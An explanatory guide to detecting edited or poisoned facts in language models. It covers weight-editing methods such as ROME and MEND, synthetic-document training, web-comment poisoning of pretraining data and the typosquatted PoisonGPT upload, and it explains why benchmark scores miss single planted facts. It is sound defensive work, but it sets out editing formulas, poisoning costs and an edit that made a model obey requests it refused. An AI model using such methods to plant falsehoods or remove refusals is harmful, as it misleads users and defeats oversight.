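# Detecting edited or poisoned facts in language models

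## What an edited or poisoned fact is, and how it gets into a model

A planted fact is a specific falsehood that someone has deliberately put into a language model. Someone with the right access can change the model's answer to one factual question while leaving nearly all its other answers alone. They can do this by editing the model's weights (the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine every output), by training the model further, or by getting false text into its training data. Open models are the most exposed because anyone can download one, alter it and upload it again under a plausible name, as a security company did in a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT.

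### How a model produces a fact

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities are its output distribution. After the prompt "The capital of Australia is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Canberra", a little on "Sydney" and almost none on "purple". Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model contains no list of countries and capitals that a checker could read.

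Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Australia, has capital, Canberra). An edit keeps the subject and relation but changes the object, here to Sydney. Many prompts can elicit the same fact, such as "Australia's capital city is" and "Which city is the capital of Australia?" An editor who wants the falsehood to reach users needs the model to answer "Sydney" to both.

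Between the prompt and the output distribution lie the model's layers, often several dozen of them. Each token starts as a vector, a long row of numbers, and every layer adds something to it:

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the hidden state of token i at layer l. The term a comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m comes from a feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time. The last token's hidden state at the last layer determines the output distribution.

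Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced where along this path the object enters. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 factual statements, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then repeated the noisy runs, each time restoring one hidden state to its value from the noise-free run. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward networks contributed up to 6.6 points at this site, and attention only 1.6. Meng and colleagues inferred that feed-forward networks in the middle layers take a vector representing the subject as input and output what the model has memorised about it.

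That inference is open to dispute. *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning* (Tan, Zhang and Fu, 2023) cites work by Hase and colleagues in which this kind of tracing gave little help in choosing the best layer to edit. Still, edits based on the theory do work, which is what matters for detecting them.

### Editing the weights directly

Locate-and-edit methods go straight to the middle-layer weights that the tracing points to. The best known is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from the same paper by Meng and colleagues. It treats one matrix W in one feed-forward network as a lookup table. An input vector k, the key, stands for "Australia", and the output Wk carries what the model has memorised about Australia. The editor works out a different output t that would lead the model to continue with "Sydney", and then changes W just enough for k to produce t:

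W' = W + u·vᵀ

The vector v determines which subjects the edit affects. For any incoming vector x, the product vᵀx is a single number, large when x resembles k, the key for Australia, and close to zero for most other subjects. The edited layer adds the vector u to its output in proportion to that number, so W'x = Wx + u(vᵀx). To calculate v, the edit uses v = C⁻¹k, where C describes how keys vary across ordinary text, so v gives less weight to what many subjects have in common. The vector u = (t − Wk)/(vᵀk) is the difference between the wanted output t and the old output Wk, scaled so that the edited layer outputs exactly t when x = k. When x is the key for Peru, the output stays almost the same.

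Every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same vector vᵀ, which is what "rank one" means, and this regularity is one of the traces that a search of the weights can look for. (Readers who go on to Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, should know that they lay the matrix out the other way round, so u and v trade places.)

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they built for the purpose. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false object a higher probability than the true one on 96.4% of reworded prompts. The researchers also tested neighbours, which are other subjects for which the true object is still correct, such as other buildings in Seattle after an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris. The model still favoured the true object in 75.4% of those cases, compared with 78.1% before any edit.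 Ordinary fine-tuning on the same statements lowered that figure to 40.4%, which makes it much less precise than ROME and much easier to notice.

Another way to edit a fact is to use a hypernetwork, a smaller network whose output is a change to the main model's weights. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced one such method, MEND. It starts from the gradient, the direction in which fine-tuning on the new answer would push the weights. Following that gradient directly tends to overfit, so that the model gives the new answer for only one wording of the question, or gives it to unrelated questions too. MEND therefore trains the hypernetwork on many example edits to turn the gradient into a more precise change. The training rewards the new answer on a reworded question and penalises any shift in the output distribution on an unrelated one.

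The hypernetwork can process the gradient from a single token efficiently because that gradient is a rank-one matrix, the product of two vectors. With vectors of length 10,000, the hypernetwork handles 20,000 numbers instead of 100 million. For a batch of facts, MEND adds up the separate changes, which can cancel each other out. Tan and colleagues' method, MALMEN, instead solves a least-squares problem to find one change to each matrix that has nearly the same effect on every key as that key's own change would have had. They used it to edit thousands of facts at once.

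Editing facts doesn't take long. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, took a little over 12 hours with ROME, or about four seconds each. The same number took 98 seconds with a MEND hypernetwork that was already trained.

People can also use these tools to do harm. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, wrote a set of false claims, such as that vaccines contain microchips, and edited them one at a time into five open models. Editing commonsense claims into Llama 3 8B with ROME raised the share of direct questions that got the false answer from 1% to 90%. The share was 70% for rephrased questions and 72% for questions that used another name for the subject ("immunizations" for "vaccines"). Claims full of rare technical terms were harder to insert, and 52% of direct questions about them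 got the false answer. Results also varied widely between models, and ROME reached only 45% on Alpaca 7B for the commonsense claims. Such variation is less of a problem for an attacker who can try several methods and keep the one that works.

### Training on false text

In synthetic document fine-tuning, ordinary training determines which weights change. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method, which starts with a several-paragraph description of a world where the false claim is true, including background and supporting reasons. A language model then writes a large and varied set of documents set in that world, such as news stories, textbook passages and academic papers, and the target model trains on them as it would on any text. Slocum and colleagues trained a model with 70 billion weights on 40,000 such documents per fact, mixed with an equal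 number of ordinary web pages. The model therefore learns the false claim along with supporting evidence, whereas a locate-and-edit change inserts only a triple. Safety researchers use the technique openly to study how models behave when they hold a known false belief.

An attacker can poison a model's training data without access to the model, by placing false text where it is likely to be collected for training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this would work through public comment sections. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies most open training sets, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In simulation, 71.9% of the comments they inserted survived the conversion of web pages to plain text. Filters for format, language and quality then let through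 5.5% of the pages. The product of these three rates is about 0.13%, or roughly one success per 750 pages attempted.

Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of the archive would be more documents than all of Wikipedia supplies to one leading open training set (0.067%). The comparison assumes that an attacker tries every page on the crawled web. Earlier work found that about 250 poisoned documents can install a trigger, an input feature that switches on a hidden behaviour. Graf and colleagues' more telling estimate is that getting 250 documents through would take attempts on between 100,000 and a million pages, which automated commenting can manage. They posted nothing on live websites and used only one open filtering pipeline to test whether documents would survive, so the figure for a commercial developer could be well above or below theirs.

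How such comments affect a finished model is less certain than how they get into its training data. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on data with comments favouring one brand over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When the comments made up 0.1% of training tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured brand in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model of the same size. After instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the figures were closer, at 54.0% and 51.3%. A brand preference is also easier to change than a fact with one right answer. These results don't prove that a comment campaign can make a current commercial model give the wrong capital for Australia, but they do mean that filtered web data can't be assumed to be clean.

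### How much of the model changes, and how far the falsehood spreads

ROME alters one matrix in one layer. In Youssef and colleagues' experiments, MEMIT, ROME's successor for editing facts in batches, and AlphaEdit, a later method in the same family, each altered five matrices, and MEND altered six. Fine-tuning on documents is not inherently confined to a few matrices. Poison in the original training data is even less confined, because the model learns the falsehood along with everything else, with no distinct point before or after it was added. Changes to fewer weights generally leave a more compact trace.

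Edits also tend to leave the falsehood more isolated. If Sydney were Australia's capital, the federal parliament would presumably sit in New South Wales and embassies would have Sydney addresses. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tested whether edits carry over to related facts like these and found that the prominent methods often failed. ROME's edits apply in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" takes two edits. MEND is trained to carry an edit over to rewordings of the fact, but not to its consequences. *PropMEND* (2025) tried to address this by changing what the hypernetwork trains on.

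Slocum and colleagues compared the routes on 24 false claims, among them that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. Some tests asked about the claim directly. Others measured its spread through tasks that didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules in a commercial bakery, or estimating a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. Models fine-tuned on synthetic documents used the false temperature in these tasks, but models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. Blatant falsehoods, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, were harder to implant than plausible ones.

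Newer evidence suggests that edits are less isolated than earlier tests indicated. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the classic editing methods to recent chat models and asked them multi-step questions in ordinary conversation. In a high proportion of cases, the models used the edited fact to reach the final answer. Earlier tests required the model to complete a sentence with the answer immediately, whereas a chat model can recall the edited fact in one step and combine it with other knowledge in the next. This result can be reconciled with Slocum and colleagues' findings, because a multi-step question names the edited subject and so prompts the model to recall the edited fact, while a question about a maintenance budget does not. Anyone checking a current model should expect a directly edited falsehood to appear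 in reasoning about its subject, though it may not appear elsewhere.

Edits also affect answers their makers did not intend to change. Ye and colleagues asked three MEMIT-edited models a different question about the edited subject. If the edit had made Sydney the capital of Australia, this would be like asking for Australia's currency. In 70% to 75% of cases, the planted object had a higher probability than the right answer, as if "Sydney" outranked "dollar". When they kept the relation and changed the subject, as in asking for the capital of Peru, this happened in 18% to 21% of cases. MEMIT had in effect tied the new object to the subject's name whatever the question, so a checker can look for an edit by asking other questions about the same subject.

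False statements in the prompt can also change a model's answers, even when its weights contain no false fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept whatever facts a marked part of the prompt supplied, and compared them with 25 models that had each learned one false fact from 10,000 synthetic documents. The models given false facts in the prompt abandoned them more readily under repeated objections. Anyone who finds a strange answer in a deployed product should therefore read the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, before suspecting the weights.

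### Tampering and falsehood are different findings

If a model says the capital of Australia is Sydney, someone may have planted the error, or the model may be weak and have learned it from the web, where it is common. The answer alone isn't enough to tell which. Outdated facts cause similar confusion. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a model trained in 2019 that still ranks Theresa May above Boris Johnson as the British prime minister. Edits can also be benign. Youssef and colleagues illustrate editing with a change of German chancellor from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz. That update is correct, but ROME would write it with the same formula it uses for a false one.

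*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) introduced edit detection as a task and sorts facts into "edited" and "unedited". It counts anything learned in pretraining as unedited, whether true or false. A positive result is therefore evidence that someone edited the fact, but a person still has to check whether the new content is wrong. Facts learned from poisoned pretraining data also count as unedited, so a negative result does not rule out this kind of poisoning.

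| What lies behind the answer | Would a perfect fact-check object? | Would a perfect edit detector object? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error picked up in training | Yes | No |
| Outdated fact | Yes | No |
| Legitimate update by editing | No | Yes |
| Falsehood planted by editing | Yes | Yes |
| Falsehood planted through pretraining data | Yes | No |

The two tests can identify a planted edit only when used together, and neither can distinguish poisoned pretraining data from an honest mistake. Telling those apart requires evidence about where the training text came from. Intent is even harder to determine. Chen and colleagues compared models edited to insert misinformation with models edited to correct errors, and saw no noticeable difference between them on general benchmarks.

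### What the checker can see

How much of this a checker can investigate depends on their access to the model. A checker with only chat access can ask for the suspect fact directly (a direct probe), reword the question, ask about the fact's consequences, and argue with the model's answers. They can also search for triggers by trial and error, to a limited extent. All of these methods require some idea of which facts to ask about.

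Some services also return output probabilities, so the checker can see how probable "Sydney" is and which answers rank next. This helps because locate-and-edit methods tend to make the planted answer unusually probable. *Has this Fact been Edited?* used the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities as one of its two kinds of evidence. In principle, a checker with only chat access can approximate these probabilities by sending the same prompt many times and counting the replies.

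A checker who has the model's weights can record hidden states while the model processes a suspect fact and train a linear probe on them, a simple classifier that tries to separate true statements from false ones. The checker can also search the weight matrices for signs of an edit, which doesn't require a list of suspect facts, and try to remove any edit found.

A checker is in the strongest position with access to both the model's weights and a reference model, which is a trusted earlier or original version. If the only change is a single ROME edit, subtracting one set of weights from the other reveals a rank-one difference in one matrix and zeros everywhere else. If the publisher has also fine-tuned the model for legitimate reasons, the weights may differ throughout, and the checker has to compare the models' behaviour as well. For a fact planted in pretraining data, a clean original may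 never have existed. The nearest substitute is a model trained on text from before the poison appeared, but it will differ from the suspect model in many ways unrelated to the poison. The checker also needs independent grounds for trusting the reference model, because comparing two versions that contain the same falsehood won't reveal it.

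## Why overall accuracy scores miss a single false fact

People usually check a language model by running a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and comparing the overall score with an earlier version's. MMLU, a well-known benchmark, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The overall score is a poor way to find a planted fact because the benchmark probably has no question about it, and even if it does, one changed answer barely affects the score.

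### One question in 14,042

An edit that turns one right answer into a wrong one lowers an MMLU score by 1/14,042, or 0.007 percentage points. The ordinary uncertainty in the score is far larger. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random sample from all the questions that could have been on it. The standard error of a score p on n questions is then

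SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that scores 70% on MMLU, the standard error is 0.39 percentage points, or about 54 questions. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 106 questions, in each direction.

Even 54 may be too low, because the formula assumes the questions are independent. A model's answers to questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together, and Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

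A longer test makes the problem worse. With n questions, the weight of each one falls as 1/n, but the standard error falls only as 1/√n. On a test ten times as long as MMLU, the standard error would equal about 172 questions instead of 54. Adding questions helps only if some of them are about the planted fact.

Miller recommends giving the suspect model and its original the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. This helps because both models face the same easy and hard questions, so the noise from the choice of questions mostly cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that controlled comparisons can detect differences several times smaller this way. But suppose an edit turns d right answers wrong on a test of n questions and changes nothing else. The score falls by d/n, and the standard error of that fall is about √d/n, so the fall is about √d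 standard errors. If only one answer changes, the fall is about one standard error, well short of the usual threshold of 1.96. A checker who has both models would do better to ignore the score and read the list of questions whose answers changed. After a single precise edit that list should be short, though it will reveal the falsehood only if the test has a question about it.

### PoisonGPT and the wrong benchmark

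The best-known demonstration of an edited model passing a benchmark is *PoisonGPT* (2023). Huynh and Hardouin of Mithril Security used ROME to change one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it completed "The first man who landed on the moon was" with "Yuri Gagarin". They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, under the name EleuterAI, with the "h" missing. Its accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by 0.1 points. They argued that if a site had screened uploads with that test, any threshold that let the original through would have let the edited model through too.

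That is correct, but ToxiGen could not have caught the change, because it tests whether a model can recognise toxic statements about minority groups, and none of its answers depend on who first walked on the moon. The 0.1-point difference shows that the edit left an unrelated ability alone, which is useful to an attacker. It doesn't show how the model would have done on a history test, and a single question about the moon landing would have exposed the edit. Huynh and Hardouin also wrote that the model answers accurately on everything except the target prompt, which one benchmark can't establish. Work by Ye and colleagues on other questions about an edited subject suggests that this claim is often untrue. Mithril Security was about to launch a product for proving where a model came from, so it had a commercial reason to present testing as hopeless.

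Its broader point about screening still holds. A pass mark has to allow for normal differences in accuracy between models, and these are much larger than the effect of one edit.

### Medical facts

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2023) tested the same idea on a larger scale in *Medical Foundation Models Are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks*. They used a rank-one edit like ROME's to insert 1,038 false biomedical statements, such as that insulin treats low blood sugar (it treats high blood sugar). Before the edits, GPT-J gave the false ending a higher probability than the true one in 2.4% of cases. Afterwards it did so in 99.7% of cases, and in 95.0% when the prompt was reworded.

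To see whether a general test would reveal the edits, they measured perplexity on medical text. Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A perplexity of 18 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens. GPT-J's perplexity was 7.82 both before and after the edits. In the smallest model tested, a version of GPT-2 with 345 million weights, perplexity rose from 18.47 to 18.48.

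The change is so small because the formula averages over all tokens. If a 10,000-token text correctly states the edited fact once, and the edit cuts the probability of the right word there from 50% to 0.1%, that token adds log(500), about 6.2, to the sum. This adds only about 0.0006 to the average, which raises perplexity from 18.47 to 18.48. Even this small rise depends on the text mentioning the fact, and most test texts won't.

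An exam can miss many edited facts even when its questions cover them. For the journal version, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), the team wrote 1,048 false statements linked to questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination and edited them into Llama 3 8B. The edited model answered only 36.0% of the questions differently from the original, although the team had written a falsehood for each one. An exam is much less likely to detect a single falsehood that an attacker plants without looking at any exam.

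Medical benchmarks can also miss the effects of poisoned training data. Alber and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) simulated an attack on the Pile, a large open training set, by adding machine-written misinformation on chosen medical topics. According to NYU Langone, where they did the work, corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm, and the most popular open benchmarks did not identify the poisoned models. TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at that level of poisoning, though clean models also make medical mistakes, so the poison did not cause all of those errors. The researchers estimated that attacking a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 generated articles and cost under $100.

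This result is more worrying than PoisonGPT's, because the poison covered whole topics and the benchmarks were about medicine. The way the researchers measured harm probably explains part of it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) note in *Misinformation Without Triggers* that Alber and colleagues had clinicians review passages the models had written, without knowing which model wrote each one. A multiple-choice exam only records which option a model picks, and a model can pick well and still write something false in its own words. Alber and colleagues' remedy was to screen what models write against a graph of known medical relationships.

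### Why the original model is the wrong yardstick

Score changes are also hard to interpret when a falsehood was planted by training, because further training on any narrow body of text can shift a model's scores, whether the text is true or false.

Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, fine-tuned 12 open models on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples taught the models to include a chosen word, such as the name of a country, in a particular kind of writing, such as poems. Under the settings most favourable to the attack, 11 of the 12 models did so in more than 70% of cases. Scores on MMLU and two other general benchmarks changed by 1.0 point on average and never by more than 3.4. This suggests that poisoning is hard to detect from benchmark scores, although these models learned to favour a word, not to state a false fact. The study can't separate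 the poison's effect on scores from that of the ordinary examples, because it compared each poisoned model with the original, which had trained on neither.

A matched control, which is a model trained in the same way but on true statements instead of false ones, separates the two effects. Tian and Rizoiu built such controls for two falsehoods, starting each time from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model with 9 billion weights. In the first pair, one model trained on text in which the capital of Spain was Madrid, and the other on matching text in which it was Beijing. In the second, one model trained on documents that placed the spleen on the left side of the body, where it is, and the other on documents that placed it on the right. Each set of spleen documents had 337,446 tokens and used the words "left" and "right" 1,979 times.

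The researchers then ran all the models on MMLU. The first two rows of the table show results for questions asked on their own, and the last row shows results with five worked examples before each question.

| MMLU score (%) | Base model | Truthful control | Poisoned model | Poisoned minus base | Poisoned minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Spain | 77.35 | 73.28 | 72.97 | −4.39 | −0.31 |
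| Side of the spleen | 77.35 | 69.56 | 69.35 | −8.0 | −0.21 |
| Capital of Spain, five examples | 72.07 | 73.24 | 72.08 | +0.01 | −1.16 |

The change from the base model always splits into two parts, one for training of this kind and one for the false content:

poisoned − base = (control − base) + (poisoned − control)

For the spleen, training on 3,000 short documents lowered the model's accuracy by 7.8 points when everything they said about the spleen was true. The drop was 0.2 points larger when the claims were false. That difference is within the margin of error, as is the 0.31-point difference for the capital. Someone who compared the poisoned model only with the base model would see an 8-point drop and might well blame the poison, even though the model trained on true claims dropped almost as much.

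The last row shows the opposite mistake, which is to take an unchanged score as proof that nothing happened. With five examples, the poisoned model scored almost exactly the same as the base model, while the truthful control gained more than a point. The poisoned model was 1.16 points behind the control, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 1.65. The loss from the false content had cancelled out the gain from training. Tian and Rizoiu ran this version of the test after they had seen the other results, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on the size of that loss, but it is enough to show that an unchanged score can hide a real change.

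Matched controls are also needed to interpret results other than benchmark scores. In a separate experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either true or false capitals, then asked it which of two groups of cities contained a country's capital, with A or B as the only valid answers. The model trained on false capitals gave invalid replies to 648 of 768 prompts. The model trained on true capitals failed on all 768, repeating a passage from its training text each time, so the invalid replies can't be attributed to the false capitals.

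A single control is not always enough, because training runs differ by chance. When Tian and Rizoiu repeated the capital experiment with new random seeds, the poisoned model's score minus the truthful model's was −0.31 points in the first pair, −0.35 in the second and +10.45 in the third. The third gap was large because the truthful model happened to train badly and scored 61%, not because the false belief about Spain improved the poisoned model. The usual confidence interval doesn't include this variation between training runs, only the variation from the choice of questions.

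The order of a test's answer options can affect a model's score more than a false fact does. After training on the true capital, the model chose option D on 40.6% of questions, up from 24.2% before, while the poisoned model chose D on 28.8%. The poisoned model initially scored 0.31 points lower than the truthfully trained one, but it scored 0.48 points higher when the researchers rotated the order of the options and averaged the results.

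Someone checking a downloaded model will rarely have a matched control, since making one requires knowing what the model was trained on. Controls are mainly useful to researchers studying the effects of poisoning and to developers comparing versions of their own training data. Someone without a control can still compare several ordinary fine-tuned versions of the same base model to see how much scores vary without tampering, but neither a drop nor a steady score is evidence about a particular fact.

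### Scores for each subject

Breaking the overall score down by subject reveals losses that the average hides. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's comparisons, the model that had learned the false capital scored 0.46 points higher overall than a version of the base model that had only been instruction-tuned, but 16 points lower on MMLU's Global Facts section and 15 points lower on Abstract Algebra. The two models had different kinds of training, so these losses can't be attributed to the false fact.

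Subject scores can also be a clue to what the extra training was about. Compared with the base model, the capital-trained model lost 12 points on Global Facts and the spleen-trained model only 2. On College Medicine, the capital-trained model lost 0.6 points and the spleen-trained model 9.2. A checker who saw a fine-tuned model do unusually badly in medicine would have reason to ask it more medical questions.

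The lower Anatomy score does not show that the model learned something false about medicine, because training on a true claim lowered the score about as much. The base model answered 106 of 135 Anatomy questions correctly. The model trained on the misplaced spleen answered 85, a loss of 15.6 points, and the truthful control answered 84. Four subjects, three of them in mathematics, lost at least 10 points after both kinds of false training, although the capital of Spain and the position of the spleen have little to do with mathematics.

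Scores on smaller sections are also noisier. A score near 80% on 135 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points. A checker who looks at 57 subjects should expect two or three to cross the usual 5% significance threshold by chance.

Comparing answers to individual questions doesn't reliably reveal a planted fact either. Between the truthful and poisoned capital models, Tian and Rizoiu found 768 questions that only the truthful one got right and 724 that only the poisoned one did. One planted fact would be hard to find among nearly 1,500 disagreements. For the spleen, they searched all of MMLU and found six questions containing "spleen" or "splenic", two of them about its location. The poisoned model got both of those right. Yet for all 12 statements they tested about the spleen's position, it assigned a higher probability to the false version than to the true one. A benchmark can therefore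 include questions about a planted fact and still not reveal it, perhaps because the false answer is not among the options.

### What a general benchmark can still reveal

General benchmarks are still worth running, since they take little compute and can detect damage to the whole model. Many edits are too imprecise to leave the score unchanged. The fine-tuning that Meng and colleagues compared with ROME disturbed many neighbouring facts along with its target, and some ROME edits damage a model badly enough to raise its perplexity on ordinary text. The 8-point fall after the spleen training would also be easy to spot, and a fall that large in a supposedly untouched copy needs an explanation, even if the cause turns out to be innocent.

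Benchmarks also work well when the change affects most of their questions. Han and colleagues also used their editing method to make Llama 3 comply with requests that it should refuse. On a benchmark of such requests, the share that succeeded rose from 2% to 58%. The edit was again confined to one layer, but nearly every question tested the behaviour it had changed. For a planted fact, a similar test would consist of questions about that fact and others like it.

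## Choosing which facts to test, and how many

Most checkers start without knowing which fact, if any, someone has planted. They can test facts at random, which is very unlikely to find a single falsehood, or they can decide in advance which facts matter most and test every one of those.

### The odds of a random hit

Suppose a share p of the facts a model holds are planted. A question about one randomly chosen fact misses them all with probability 1 − p, and n independent questions all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of hitting at least one is therefore

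P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, (1 − p)ⁿ has to equal 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The top of that fraction is about −3, and for small p the bottom is almost exactly −p, so

n ≈ 3/p

With 10 planted facts among 100 million, p is one in 10 million and the checker needs about 30 million questions. A thousand questions would have a 0.01% chance of including a planted fact. A test as long as MMLU would have a 0.14% chance, even if its questions were a random sample of the 100 million facts.

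The formula allows the same fact to come up twice, so a checker who never repeats a fact needs about 26 million questions instead of 30 million. If there is only one planted fact, testing half of all facts gives a 50% chance of finding it. Finding it with 95% probability requires testing 95% of them, or 95 million.

The estimate also assumes that the model gives the false answer whenever a question is about a planted fact. If it does so only with probability r, the number of questions needed rises to 3/(pr). In Chen and colleagues' experiments, 52% of direct questions about technical claims got the planted answer. At that rate, the number needed rises from 30 million to 58 million.

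If a checker asks n random questions and finds no planted fact, they can be 95% confident that the share of planted facts is below 3/n. After 3,000 questions, that limit is 0.1%. This is good evidence against widespread tampering, but a model with 100 million facts could still contain almost 100,000 planted ones.

### How many facts a model holds

The figure of 100 million is realistic. It comes from GPTKB, a project that tries to write down everything a model knows. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, analysed a version with over 100 million triples about 6.1 million subjects, which the project extracted from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for over $14,000. The software starts by asking the model for all the facts it knows about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then does the same for each new name that appears in the answers. The question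 sets that Ghosh and colleagues list for comparison contain 18,000 to 3.9 million facts.

The true number is probably higher. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), which introduced the method, describes its results as a lower bound because better prompts might draw out more. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) also points out that the large runs never terminated on their own.

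Open-ended prompts also fail to elicit many facts. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked 20 models for everything they knew about subjects drawn from Wikipedia, then compared the answers with facts from Wikipedia and the web. No model produced more than 35% of the reference facts. A model may well know many of the others and give them when asked directly, so an open-ended prompt can easily miss a planted fact that a direct question would reveal.

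Asking 30 million questions would take about 44 days and cost about $4,400, at the average rate of a more recent run. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) built GPTKB 2.0, which has 38.4 million triples, mainly from GPT-5.1. This took 47.7 million calls to OpenAI's models, 70 days and $6,992. The estimate is rough because a cheaper model handled many of the calls, but plenty of organisations could afford that amount.

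The bigger problem is checking the answers. When a person checked 200 of the GPTKB 2.0 triples against the web, 94.5% were true, 2.0% were false, and the rest were somewhere in between. If 2% of 30 million answers were false, there would be 600,000 errors to go through, and only about three would be planted. At five minutes each, that would take one person 25 years of full-time work. The 2% is based on only four triples, and an automated judge rated 0.5% of a sample of 1,000 false, but even that rate would mean 150,000 errors. An automated judge rated only 75% of the GPT-4.1 facts true.

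Random questions would also neglect important topics. Ghosh and colleagues sorted 1,000 randomly chosen subjects by field and found that 84% belonged to the humanities or the arts and 0.0% to health. A checker drawing questions from that collection would ask many about films and minor historical figures but almost none about medicine, where a false answer could kill someone.

### Wordings, languages and contexts

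Each fact can also be tested with many questions. Five wordings in ten languages, each asked both on its own and at the end of a long conversation, make 100 questions per fact, or 10 billion questions for 100 million facts.

The number of rewordings a checker needs depends on how widely the falsehood shows up. Chen and colleagues got the planted answer to 70% of rephrased questions about commonsense claims. If each rewording had an independent 70% chance of revealing the edit, a checker would miss it 30% of the time with one rewording, 9% with two and 0.2% with five. The real miss rate with five will be higher, because an edit that doesn't show up with one rewording is less likely to show up with the next. Still, most of the benefit comes from the first few. Some edits show up only with very specific prompts, and no practical number of rewordings can rule those out.

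The direction of the question also matters. Ghosh and colleagues took 100 cases in which GPT-4.1 had named one person as another's spouse but the reverse statement was missing, and asked the model for the reverse. It gave the right name in 9% of cases, no answer in 13%, and a made-up answer in the rest. A ROME edit also works in only one direction, so a checker who asks the question the other way round can miss it.

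Language probably matters more than wording. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski repeatedly extracted GPT-4.1-mini's knowledge of ancient Babylon. When they changed nothing between runs, 58.3% of the names in one run had a close match in another. Starting from a different name or adding randomness hardly changed this figure, but switching languages lowered it to 21.8%. Some of that drop may be because names are harder to match across languages. The experiment also measured which subjects appeared in the model's output, not whether its answers to the same question changed. Still, a checker shouldn't assume that a model that passes in English would pass in Turkish.

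### Listing the facts that would do most harm

Instead of testing facts at random, testers can list the facts whose falsification would do the most harm and test them all. For a model that hospital staff will use, the list might contain 5,000 drug doses. Asking about each dose in five wordings takes 25,000 questions, which would cost less than $4 at the average rate for GPTKB 2.0 and under $400 at a hundred times that rate. The chance of catching a falsified dose then depends only on whether that dose is on the list and whether the questions bring out the false answer, not on how many other facts the model holds.

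Ordinary errors remain a problem, though a much smaller one. If the model gets 5% of the doses wrong without any tampering, a single planted fact is mixed in with some 250 ordinary errors. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes about 21 hours. A hospital may not need to know which error someone planted, because any wrong dose is dangerous, but an investigator who has to establish whether someone tampered with the model does.

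A checker can rank facts by potential harm by estimating how many people will ask about each one, how likely they are to act on the answer without checking it, and how bad the result would be. The checker can also consider who would gain from a falsehood, since a commercial rival and a vandal would choose different targets. Medical facts rank high on most of these counts, and Han and colleagues falsified such facts by altering only 1.1% of a model's weights.

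A useful list of facts to test can be very short. *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) condenses standard guidance on secure programming into 40 rules, such as how to stop an attacker from slipping commands into a database query. A coding assistant that had learned one of these rules wrongly could introduce the same security hole into thousands of programs. Testing all 40 rules in five wordings each takes 200 questions.

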